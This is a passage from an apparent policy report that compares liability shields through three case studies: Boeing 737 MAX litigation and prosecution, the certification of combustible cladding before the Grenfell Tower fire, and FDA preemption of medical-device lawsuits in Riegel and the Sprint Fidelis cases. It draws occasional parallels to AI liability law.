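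The court left open the possibility that a maker might still escape liability if it could not satisfy both the FAA and state law. Lycoming made this argument, but in 2018 the same court ruled against it again, because the company could have asked the FAA to approve a safer design and had not shown that the FAA would have refused. The argument would have been hard for Boeing to make too, since the FAA did approve a safer MCAS once Boeing proposed one.

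*Sikkelee* binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the main MAX suits were in Chicago. Courts elsewhere have also mostly allowed design claims to proceed. But in 2005 the Sixth Circuit held that federal law displaced a claim that a manufacturer had failed to warn pilots. A claim based only on the missing manual pages might have faced the same objection in some courts.

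Because Boeing admitted liability, no jury in the Ethiopian cases had to weigh the plane's certification. If one had, the families could have cited the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that Boeing departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard or design around it. Under the ordinary rule, a jury could find negligence on such evidence, but the March 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have protected a developer in Boeing's position.

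### What the families received

Boeing settled most of the civil claims privately. The Lion Air families, most of them Indonesian, faced further obstacles to suing in the United States. Suing the FAA would have meant overcoming the government's immunities.

In November 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with nearly all the families suing over the Ethiopian crash. It accepted sole responsibility for the crash and for compensatory damages, which cover losses such as income, companionship and the victim's own suffering. In return, the families gave up punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The only question left for a jury was how much compensation to award for each death.

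The families no longer had to prove that the design was defective or risk losing their cases. Boeing avoided a trial about what its managers had known and the possibility of a very large punitive award. Nadia Milleron, whose 24-year-old daughter Samya Stumo died in the Ethiopian crash, objected in an interview republished in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme* that the admission had protected Boeing from scrutiny and kept the family from learning who in the company was responsible. She added that the family could still pursue executives and component makers for punitive damages.

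The first verdict came in November 2025, when a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, who had worked for the United Nations. In 2026 another Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to Stumo's family. In August 2026 a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a UN engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at that trial, more than seven years after his death, his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing accept full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

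Three verdicts are too few to show what a typical family received. Most families settled instead of going to trial, and the settlements are largely confidential. But the verdicts show how much the right to sue could be worth to a family, because the criminal case, the other public source of compensation, paid each family far less.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement filed at the same time, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid the agreed sums and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws.

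Prosecutors had not consulted the families. The fullest account of what followed is The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), which is partisan because the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, wrote it. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, found that the Justice Department had violated the families' right to be consulted, but he later ruled that he had no power to give them a remedy. In December 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit called their challenge premature.

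On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May the department decided that Boeing had breached its obligations. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms that December, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and offered a non-prosecution agreement instead.

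| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Families of the 346 victims | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines that had bought the MAX | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | No fixed sum | $455 million |
| Total | About $2.5 billion | About $1.1 billion |

The two funds for families total $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. An equal split would be about $2.7 million for each person who died, roughly a tenth of the smallest of the three jury awards. In 2021 the airlines received more than three times as much as the families.

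O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he thought doing so was against the public interest. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (Reuters, via Newsmax, 2026). He had earlier said Boeing's offence might be called the deadliest corporate crime in US history.

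Thirty-one families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 others supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal, and in May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), leaving Boeing with no conviction over the crashes.

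Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The Justice Department later cited the risk of acquittal among its reasons for not taking Boeing itself to trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

The MAX case suggests that when a liability shield makes an exception for deceiving the certifier, as the Texas presumption does, the deception may be hard to prove. Congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and Boeing admitted the deception, yet prosecutors still doubted that they could persuade a jury. A family's civil suit would have required less proof than a criminal case, but a family suing alone would have started without those records.

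### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act kept delegation but limited it further. The FAA must now approve each employee who joins a large manufacturer's certifying unit and assign FAA advisers to those employees. Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face civil penalties. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.

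These rules address the MAX failures quite closely. Under them, Boeing would have had to describe MCAS fully, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the work. It is less certain that the FAA has the staff to do this well. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify serious new risks in Boeing's unit. It made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that some of the unit's staff still feared retaliation.

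Congress has also relaxed one of the Act's requirements, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified by then, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

Boeing still has its delegated authority, which the FAA renewed in 2025 for three years instead of the usual five. The FAA has been more cautious about the final inspection of each new plane, which leads to a separate certificate that it is fit to fly. It took that work back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing's staff resume issuing some of these certificates, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. That month it also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, including interfering with the independence of safety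 officials.

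## How did combustible cladding get its certificates before the Grenfell Tower fire, and who has paid since?

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of council flats in North Kensington, west London. In the early hours of 14 June 2017 a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. The flames got out through the window opening, set light to new cladding on the outside wall and reached the top of the tower in about half an hour. The fire killed 72 people.

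The makers of the Grenfell materials paid outside bodies for tests and certificates, whereas the 737 MAX was certified by a government agency that relied on Boeing's staff. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, hid its worst fire test from its certifier, and its certificate was still in force on the night of the fire. The certificate gave Arconic no immunity in English law, so the bereaved and survivors could sue. In 2023 about 900 of them settled for a reported £150 million.

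The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired appeal judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final (Phase 2) report in September 2024. The second volume, *The testing and marketing of key products*, contains the fullest account of the certificates.

### The new walls and the rules for them

The organisation that managed the council's housing refurbished the tower between 2012 and 2016. Studio E was the architect, Rydon the main contractor and Harley Facades the cladding specialist. Workers fixed foam insulation boards to the old concrete, left a gap for ventilation and hung thin metal-faced panels in front to keep off the rain.

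The panels were Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, a 3mm sheet of polyethylene between two 0.5mm sheets of aluminium. Polyethylene is a plastic that melts and burns fiercely. Most of the insulation was Celotex RS5000, and about 5% was Kingspan's K15. The inquiry found that the polyethylene was the main reason the fire spread so fast up, down and around the building, and that the foam insulation behind the panels made it spread faster and further.

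The Building Regulations required external walls to adequately resist the spread of fire. Government guidance, Approved Document B, described two ways to meet this requirement on buildings over 18 metres tall.

A designer could choose suitable materials one by one. The outer surface had to be rated British Class 0 or European Class B, and the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", which plastic foams are not. Class 0 was a weak test of a panel like Reynobond because it measured how the surface behaved, and the surface was aluminium.

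Alternatively, the designer could rely on a large-scale test under the BS 8414 standard, in which a laboratory builds a section of the complete wall and lights a fire at its base. This route allowed combustible insulation, but a pass covered only a wall with the same components in the same arrangement.

### Reynobond: the test the certifier never saw

Fabricators either left Reynobond panels flat for builders to rivet to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, cut grooves in them and folded the edges to make shallow trays, called cassettes, which hung on hidden rails.

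In December 2004 a French laboratory, CSTB, tested the riveted and cassette versions of the cladding panel for Arconic. The riveted panel appeared to reach Class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the heat output had passed 400 kilowatts, and it could not give the cassette a Class B rating. According to the inquiry, cassettes burn worse because grooving the aluminium exposes more of the core, the folded edges trap molten polyethylene, and the skins, without rivets to hold them, can bend away from the core.

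Even the riveted result was suspect, because Claude Wehrle, who handled the technical side of Reynobond sales, wrote in a 2016 email that Arconic had passed by "arranging" the test. Arconic dismissed the cassette result as a fluke, did not repeat the test until 2011, and told customers that Reynobond was Class B however it was fixed.

To sell the panels for British housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses building products. Their March 2007 contract required Arconic to hand over all its test data and report anything new. In May the BBA asked for fire data on the polyethylene panel. Wehrle sent the result of the riveted test, called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE", and did not mention the cassette test. The inquiry concluded that he had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA.

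The BBA also made serious mistakes. At Arconic's suggestion, it assessed the panel as it left the factory, although nobody would put it on a building in that form and the European test could not be run on it. Its proof of Class 0 covered only a different version of Reynobond, which had a fire-retardant core. It accepted a test of a solid aluminium sheet as evidence for the back of the panel. It also had no expert on how materials react to fire.

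The BBA issued the certificate on 14 January 2008. It covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them, and stated on its front page that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". BBA witnesses said that the guidance accepted either Class B or Class 0, and that anyone who read the fire section in full would have seen that the polyethylene version had not been tested for Class 0. The inquiry called the wording misleading and held both the BBA and Arconic responsible for it.

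### How the certificate outlived the evidence

Arconic's managers received many warnings. At a presentation in Oslo in September 2007, a consultant compared 5,000 square metres of polyethylene panels to a truck carrying 19,000 litres of oil. He asked what a supplier's responsibility would be if a building clad in them caught fire and killed 60 to 70 people. Arconic's marketing manager was worried enough to recommend working out the cost of selling only fire-retardant panels. In 2010 Wehrle told colleagues that the cassettes' failure to reach Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL".

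CSTB retested the cassettes in 2011 and stopped the test early, as it had before. A small-flame test then put them in Class E. Days after the failed test, Wehrle reported from a meeting that Arconic could still sell polyethylene cassettes in countries whose rules were "not as restrictive". Spain already applied the European classes, so Arconic could no longer sell them there, and in 2016 it told its French sales staff to offer only the fire-retardant version. Stricter standards and sales policies abroad kept the dangerous panels off buildings where a British certificate would have allowed them.

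The BBA was supposed to catch changes through a review every three years. It confirmed the certificate in June 2011, days before CSTB told Arconic about the second failed cassette test. The next review began in October 2013, and by January 2015 the BBA had written to Arconic at least twelve times without getting the information it wanted. As was its practice, it did not threaten to suspend the certificate, and it finished the review using Arconic's website and brochures. The reviewer was new and had no training in cladding or fire. The BBA assumed that a product's fire rating would not change unless the product did, although the European classification reports expired after five years.

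On 3 February 2014, Wehrle told all Arconic's sales staff that both versions of Reynobond PE were now rated Class E and that they could no longer use the Class B rating. On 23 April, the company's UK sales manager, Deborah French, sent the old certificate to Harley for the Grenfell project without comment. According to Inside Housing, Arconic had by then sold hundreds of thousands of square metres of the polyethylene panels in Britain.

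A shield that depended only on whether the certificate was in force would have covered Arconic on the night of the fire, although Arconic had abandoned the rating the certificate was based on. An exception for deceiving the certifier would have removed that protection, but victims would have had difficulty obtaining the proof, as in the MAX case. Much of the evidence reached the inquiry only because the police used European Investigation Orders to obtain documents from Arconic's French offices. Wehrle refused to give oral evidence, citing a French law that restricts disclosure to foreign courts. The BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the inquiry, and withdrew the certificate the following March.

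### Celotex RS5000: a rearranged test

Celotex, which belonged to the French group Saint-Gobain, wanted to sell foam insulation for tall buildings. The foam could not meet the rule on limited combustibility, so the company turned to the large-scale test. The test took place at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that had been privatised.

Celotex's first test wall failed in February 2014. For the second test, in May, Celotex placed fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards behind the cladding near the temperature sensors. Thinner outer panels over the boards helped to hide the change. The wall passed, and neither BRE's test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The inquiry found that BRE staff had been complicit in the arrangement and that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers.

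Celotex launched an existing foam board that summer under a new name, RS5000. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors and also certified products, issued a certificate that supported the board's use above 18 metres. Inspectors were unlikely to question a product that their own profession's body had approved.

Celotex then offered RS5000 to Harley for Grenfell. Even without the hidden boards, the test would not have justified this, because the tested wall had cement-based outer panels and Grenfell's had polyethylene ones. Celotex described the tested wall in its literature, so a careful designer could have seen the difference. But Celotex also prominently claimed that the product was suitable for buildings over 18 metres, which encouraged people to treat it as approved in general.

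### Kingspan K15: a pass for an earlier product

For years, Kingspan had made the same kind of claim about K15, a phenolic foam. On 31 May 2005, a wall containing K15 appeared to pass the large-scale test at BRE. Kingspan had covered the wall with a type of non-combustible cement-based board that nobody would use as cladding, because it hoped the result would apply to every non-combustible panel.

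BRE did not agree to that. Ivor Meredith, who organised the test for Kingspan, told the inquiry that BRE had first suggested that one pass might support a wider approval and then changed its mind. Sarah Colwell of BRE denied giving such advice, but the inquiry found Meredith's account more convincing. By January 2008 at the latest, Meredith had told his managers that the approval covered only what had been tested.

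The K15 on sale also differed from the version tested in 2005. Kingspan had changed the chemicals that expand the foam, perforated the foil on its surface and altered the manufacturing process. The new version had replaced the old by September 2006 on one account and by about August 2007 on another. Walls containing the new foam failed later tests, but Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell it and did not withdraw the test report until 2020.

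Both the BBA and LABC issued certificates for K15. In 2009 LABC accepted that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility, though Kingspan's staff knew that no phenolic foam could be one.

Kingspan's K15 foam made up a small part of the insulation installed at Grenfell in 2015, and the company learned of this only after the fire. Kingspan contributed more through its effect on the market, because selling combustible foam for tall buildings on the strength of one test showed Celotex that it could make money the same way. Inside Housing quotes the inquiry's description of "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty".

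### Who relied on the certificates, and who checked

Harley passed the Reynobond certificate to Rydon and Studio E. Rydon Maintenance's *Phase 2 Module 2 Opening Submissions* to the inquiry argued that the certificate had endorsed cassettes as equal to riveted panels. Rydon had an interest in that argument, but the inquiry read the certificate in much the same way. It also thought any reasonably competent professional should have read the whole certificate rather than relying on the Class 0 statement alone. For example, the certificate covered only three colours and finishes, and neither of the two chosen for Grenfell was among them.

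The designers and contractors each assumed someone else was responsible for fire safety. Exova, the fire consultant, never completed its fire safety strategy for the refurbished building. The council's building control department was supposed to check the work independently, but its surveyor was overworked and knew too little about cladding, and he approved the walls. French said she cared only that the product had a certificate.

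The inquiry also found that the BBA had let manufacturers influence the wording of its certificates, BRE had compromised its independence, and LABC had approved claims without properly checking them. It found that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assesses bodies such as the BBA, had not examined closely enough how they worked. Certifiers that lose clients by being strict have a financial reason to be lenient, and the auditors that AI developers hire under California's new law will have the same incentive.

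The government also had warnings. Panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in a large-scale test it commissioned in 2001, but it neither published the result nor tightened its fire safety guidance, Approved Document B. In 2013 a coroner asked it to review that guidance after a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, had killed six people, but ministers and officials did not act in time. The inquiry blamed decades of failure by central government and the construction industry. Some of the fault therefore lay in the standard itself, so honest certification would still have left part of the danger in place.

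The manufacturers disputed much of this. Arconic denied concealing information from any certifier or customer and maintained that its panels had been legal to sell in Britain. Celotex told LBC that it had reviewed its testing and marketing after the fire and promptly disclosed the results, and that independent tests had since supported the safety of the wall system described in its literature. Kingspan admitted serious past failings in its British insulation business but denied that they had caused the fire. Fox and O'Reilly note in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry* that Kingspan has long stressed how little of its K15 insulation was on the tower.

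Kingspan's point about causation has some merit, since its foam was a small part of the fuel. Arconic's denial is much harder to accept, because its president, Claude Schmidt, agreed when giving evidence that the company had deliberately hidden the truth about the cassettes from the market.

### What the victims received

About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and local residents settled their civil claims in April 2023, nearly six years after the fire. Arconic, Celotex, Rydon, the council and central government were among those that contributed to the settlement. The companies did not publish how much each had paid.

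The reported total of £150 million averages about £167,000 per claimant, but claimants' losses varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to what any one family received. English law also provides far less compensation for a death than the Chicago juries awarded in the Boeing cases. For a death in 2017, the statutory bereavement award was £12,980, shared among those entitled to it. Families could also claim for lost financial support, funeral costs and the victim's suffering before death, but English courts rarely award damages meant to punish.

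The BBA certificate did not bar these claims. A claimant who could not prove that Arconic had lied could still argue that its panels were defective or that it had been careless. The Consumer Protection Act's compliance defence would not have helped Arconic, because no enactment required the certificate. A claim against the BBA would have been harder, since English courts are cautious about making private certifiers liable to third parties.

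A liability shield like the one in California's March 2025 bill would have left these claimants worse off. Arconic might have lost its protection because of the concealed test, but Harley and Rydon, whose failings the inquiry attributed to carelessness, might well have kept theirs.

### The criminal investigation

No one has yet stood trial over the deaths. On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges, including manslaughter*. The Crown Prosecution Service has promised to decide on charges before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

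The Standard's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* reports that detectives investigating the fire examined the roles of more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations and gathered 165 million electronic files. They are having parts of the tower rebuilt, at a cost of £2 million, for possible use in court. The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* (2026) lists the council and the housing ministry among the organisations referred to prosecutors, but notes that the ministry is immune from prosecution.

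The police's lead officer acknowledged that the public inquiry may have slowed the criminal case, according to Housing Today's *Grenfell inquiry 'slowed down' criminal investigation but did not damage it*. To encourage witnesses to speak, the Attorney General had promised that prosecutors would not use their evidence to the inquiry against them. Grenfell United, which represents some of the bereaved and survivors, wants those found guilty to go to prison.

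### Who pays to reclad other buildings

The fire led to the discovery of dangerous walls on thousands of other buildings. In November 2024 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, estimated that repairing England's affected residential buildings over 11 metres tall would cost about £16.6 billion. The government intended to limit the taxpayer's long-term share to £5.1 billion and get the rest from developers, private owners and social landlords, partly through a levy on new housing. Many large developers have signed contracts to repair blocks they built.

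Product manufacturers have contributed far less. In 2022 ministers asked them to help pay but reached no agreement with the industry. For several years the bills went to leaseholders, who own their flats on long leases and had no part in choosing the cladding. Some also paid for night-time fire patrols, and many could not sell their homes. Since 2022 the law has protected most leaseholders in buildings over 11 metres from the cost of replacing cladding.

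Suing the makers was difficult because English negligence law has long limited claims for purely financial loss. Someone injured by a dangerous wall can claim, but an owner who repairs it before anyone is hurt usually cannot recover the cost from a manufacturer with whom they had no contract. The Consumer Protection Act does not cover that cost either, and claims under it generally expire ten years after the maker supplied the product.

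The Building Safety Act 2022 created new claims that do cover such losses. Section 148 applies to all construction products, but not retrospectively. The claimant must prove that the maker or seller broke a product regulation, made a misleading statement when marketing or supplying the product, or manufactured something inherently defective. The claimant must also prove that the product went into a building containing homes, that a home was unfit to live in when the work was complete, and that the defendant's failure was one of the causes. Anyone with a legal interest in the building or a home in it can recover for injury, damage to property or economic loss, and has 15 years to sue.

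Section 149 applies the same idea to the past, for cladding products only. It covers failures before the Act's provisions took effect on 28 June 2022 and allows 30 years to bring a claim, so a claim can concern work finished as long ago as 1992. Parliament exposed manufacturers to claims that did not exist when they sold the products. This is severe, because a company cannot insure against a liability that does not yet exist or allow for it in its prices. The argument for it is that taxpayers and flat owners would otherwise have had to pay, and that a manufacturer who misled nobody and broke no rule is liable only if its product was inherently defective.

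Holding a certificate is not a defence for the maker under either section. A certificate could even support the claim, because a company that promotes its product with a certificate it knows to be wrong is likely to have made a misleading statement. Owners still have to prove a cause that may date back decades, and the company may have few assets left.

### Later reform of the product rules

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings in England over 18 metres tall. In March 2025, almost eight years after the fire, it removed Class 0 from the guidance. It also set up a national regulator for construction products, but a review it commissioned reported in 2023 that the existing rules covered only about a third of products. A government consultation paper in February 2025 proposed a general safety requirement for the rest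 and closer supervision of certifiers.

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator issue the certificates. Manufacturers would have to give it a product's full testing history and report anything that might affect performance, and each certificate would include the test results behind it. The government agreed to create a single regulator but not to let it issue certificates, arguing that a body that both certified products and policed the certifiers would have a new conflict of interest. That objection does not apply to the proposal on testing history. If the BBA had been able to demand the full history from CSTB directly, it would have found the failed cassette test before it issued the certificate.

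## What happened to patients when approval of a drug or device blocked their lawsuits?

Boeing and Arconic had no immunity, so the families could sue, and both companies paid. Many American patients cannot sue the maker of the product that injured them. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully approved a medical device, federal law bars most injury claims against its maker. The Court's decisions in 2011 and 2013 set much the same limit on claims over generic drugs, and in June 2026 it extended *Riegel*'s reasoning to pesticide labels.

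These rulings protect some products and leave similar ones open to suit, so they are the best available evidence of what a shield does. Medtronic recalled a heart-device wire that the FDA had approved, and it settled the American claims for $268 million after a judge had dismissed most of them. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled an artificial hip that had gone through a lighter FDA review, which does not protect the maker from lawsuits, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. The shield explains only part of the difference, because the injuries also differed. For prescription drugs, a patient's right to sue came to depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic.

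### The FDA's two routes to market

Until 1976 federal law left regulation of new medical devices largely to the states. In the early 1970s about 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that investigators linked to serious infections and deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices by risk. The riskiest, Class III, include replacement heart valves and pacemaker pulse generators.

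Premarket approval is the demanding route to market for a Class III device. The maker submits the design, label, manufacturing specifications and evidence, and the FDA may approve the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The agency weighs benefit against risk, so it can approve a very dangerous device when patients have no better option. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. After approval, the maker may not change anything that affects safety without permission, and it must report deaths and serious injuries.

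The other route is 510(k) clearance. Congress temporarily allowed devices already on sale in 1976 to stay on the market. To keep them from having an unfair advantage over new ones, it also let a new device skip approval if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to one of them. Reviewers spent an average of 1,200 hours on an approval and about 20 on a clearance, according to figures the Supreme Court cited in the 1990s. Most devices take this route. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32, according to the *Riegel* opinion.

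The 1976 law bars states from imposing any safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Medtronic argued that this clause blocked the claims of Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery after the wire of her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The Supreme Court let all her claims go forward. The FDA had cleared the wire after comparing it with an older product and had never required Medtronic to build it in a particular way, so there was no federal design requirement for a Florida jury to contradict.

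### What *Riegel* barred

In 1996, soon after a heart attack, Charles Riegel had an angioplasty, a procedure to widen a blocked heart artery. His doctor put a Medtronic balloon catheter into the artery and inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres. The label gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres and advised against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as his. On the fifth inflation it ruptured. Riegel went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

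Medtronic had a good factual defense because the doctor had departed from the label, but it never had to use that defense against most of the claims. The FDA had fully approved the catheter in 1994, and the Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements on a particular device, because the FDA has reviewed its safety and the maker must then build it almost exactly as approved. He found that state injury law also imposes requirements, because a claimant who wins has shown that the defendant broke a legal duty, and the prospect of paying damages changes how companies behave. A New York verdict that the catheter should have been safer would therefore have added to the federal requirements, which the clause forbids.

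Scalia also defended the result as policy. He argued that a safer catheter may be less effective, and that the FDA weighs both safety and effectiveness. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", since the patients whom the device helped are not in the courtroom. This argument is serious where the regulator has weighed the danger in question, but much weaker where the danger came to light only after approval. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, pointed out that the Court had not decided what should happen in that situation.

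Ginsburg argued that Congress had never meant to take away the right to sue. More than 500 Dalkon Shield lawsuits were pending in early 1976, and she found no sign that anyone in Congress wanted to end such suits. In her view, Congress wrote the clause to give the FDA control over state approval systems for devices, such as the one California had begun to run. Patients had been suing drug makers for decades, even though drugs went through a review at least as rigorous. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had described approval and injury law as each providing "a significant, yet distinct, layer of consumer protection". By 2008 the FDA had changed its position and supported Medtronic.

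Ginsburg had the stronger argument about the law's history, but Scalia had the stronger one about its text. Justice John Paul Stevens took roughly that view. He agreed that the law's main purpose had been to give consumers more protection, but he voted with the majority because the word "requirement" covers judge-made rules. A class of patients thus lost the right to sue because of one general word, 32 years after Congress passed the law. The law set up no compensation fund for them, though Congress later created one for people injured by vaccines.

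The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists strict liability, implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labelling and sale among the claims that are barred to the extent that they go beyond the federal requirements.

### Parallel claims and fraud on the FDA

*Riegel* lets patients sue only when the maker broke the FDA's own rules. A state may then award damages because the duty under state law parallels the federal one and adds nothing to it. For example, an injured patient can sue if the approval requires a weld at 400 degrees and the factory welds at 300.

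An earlier decision, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), makes parallel claims hard to bring. Buckman, a consulting firm, had helped a manufacturer get FDA clearance for bone screws. After the FDA twice refused to clear the product for use in the spine, the firm applied for clearance to use the parts in the long bones of the arms and legs, and surgeons put them in spines. Injured patients claimed that Buckman had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the screws would otherwise not have been on the market.

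All nine justices ruled against the patients. The majority said that the FDA is responsible for policing fraud against it and needs freedom to decide how severely to respond. It also said that if patients could sue over an application, companies would bury the agency in documents to protect themselves. The federal statute allows only the government to enforce it.

Together, the two decisions leave what one trial judge called a "narrow gap" for patients' claims. *Riegel* bars a claim unless the maker broke a federal rule, and *Buckman* bars it if the patient is suing only because the maker broke that rule. The claim has to rest on a traditional state duty, such as the duty to manufacture with care, that the maker broke by the same conduct.

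*Buckman* also affects shields that make an exception for deceiving the certifier. If the FDA approved a drug's warnings, Texas gives the drug maker a presumption like the one that protected Honda, with a similar exception for misleading the agency. In 2012 the federal appeals court for Texas held in *Lofton v. McNeil* that a claimant may use this exception only if the FDA itself has found fraud. *Buckman* has limited Michigan's fraud exception in the same way. An agency may not know it was deceived, as the British Board of Agrément did not in Arconic's case, or it may know and prefer to negotiate a recall rather than make a formal finding.

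In *Buckman*, Stevens would have allowed a claim if the FDA had itself determined that the applicant had deceived it and had taken steps to remove the product. A legislature that creates both the certifier and the shield could go further and let a court decide whether there was fraud, because *Buckman* limits only the states.

### Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads

A defibrillator implanted in the chest senses a dangerous heart rhythm and sends a shock through a wire, called a lead, to restore a normal one. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a thin lead that could crack, causing the defibrillator to shock a heart that was beating normally or fail to shock one in a dangerous rhythm.

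The FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis in June 2004 through a supplement to an approval it had given in 1993 for a much earlier lead. Medtronic had gradually made its leads smaller, and the agency had approved each version. A supplement must meet the same legal standard as an original application, and it gives the maker the same protection from lawsuits.

Judge Loken (2010), in *In re Medtronic*, summarized the patients' allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage. Robert Hauser, a heart specialist in Minneapolis, found that the Sprint Fidelis lead broke more often than other leads and told both Medtronic and the FDA. Medtronic wrote to doctors suggesting that poor surgical technique might be the cause. In May 2007 it asked the FDA to approve changes to the lead without mentioning the high failure rate. It kept selling the old version after the FDA approved the new one,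 and it did not file 120 overdue injury reports until that September.

Medtronic recalled the leads in October 2007. By then, doctors had implanted more than 250,000, and in 2009 the company estimated that at least 13 people might have died because of the defect, according to CBS News' *Medtronic To Settle Sprint Fidelis Suits For $268M*.

*Riegel* came four months after the recall. In January 2009 a federal judge in Minnesota, Richard Kyle, dismissed the combined federal suits, about 1,200 by the company's count (MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009)). By October a judge had held further claims preempted, as Insurance Journal (2009) reported. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld Kyle's decision in October 2010, and its reasons show how little the bar leaves:

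- Medtronic did not have to warn patients of the defect, because the FDA had approved the wording of the label. This held even if federal law would have allowed a stronger warning.
- Medtronic could keep selling the old version after it had a better one, because the FDA had not told it to stop.
- Patients could not sue over the late injury reports, because only the government can enforce the reporting rules.
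- The recall did not remove the protection, although the FDA put it in its most serious category.

The manufacturing claim came closest to succeeding. The patients said that Medtronic's spot welds were unreliable, but to bring a parallel claim they had to name the federal requirement that the welds violated. The requirements were in the FDA's confidential approval file. The patients obtained a copy under freedom of information law, but the agency had blacked out too much for it to be useful. A magistrate judge refused to order an unredacted copy, and Kyle dismissed the case the next day. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, claimants in federal court must allege specific facts before they can demand the other side's documents.

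Loken accepted that the argument about secret files would be persuasive in a case about one badly made device. But he rejected it here because the patients' lawyers had earlier said they needed no documents, and because the patients were claiming for everyone with a Sprint Fidelis, which he saw as an attack on the approval itself. Judge Michael Melloy disagreed and would have ordered Medtronic to hand over the file. He thought that if patients had to cite a confidential specification before they could see it, hardly any would get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

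The Fifth Circuit in 2011 and the Ninth in 2013 were more generous to patients, allowing claims that a device maker had broken its state duty to warn by failing to report injuries to the FDA. A patient's chances therefore vary with where the case is heard.

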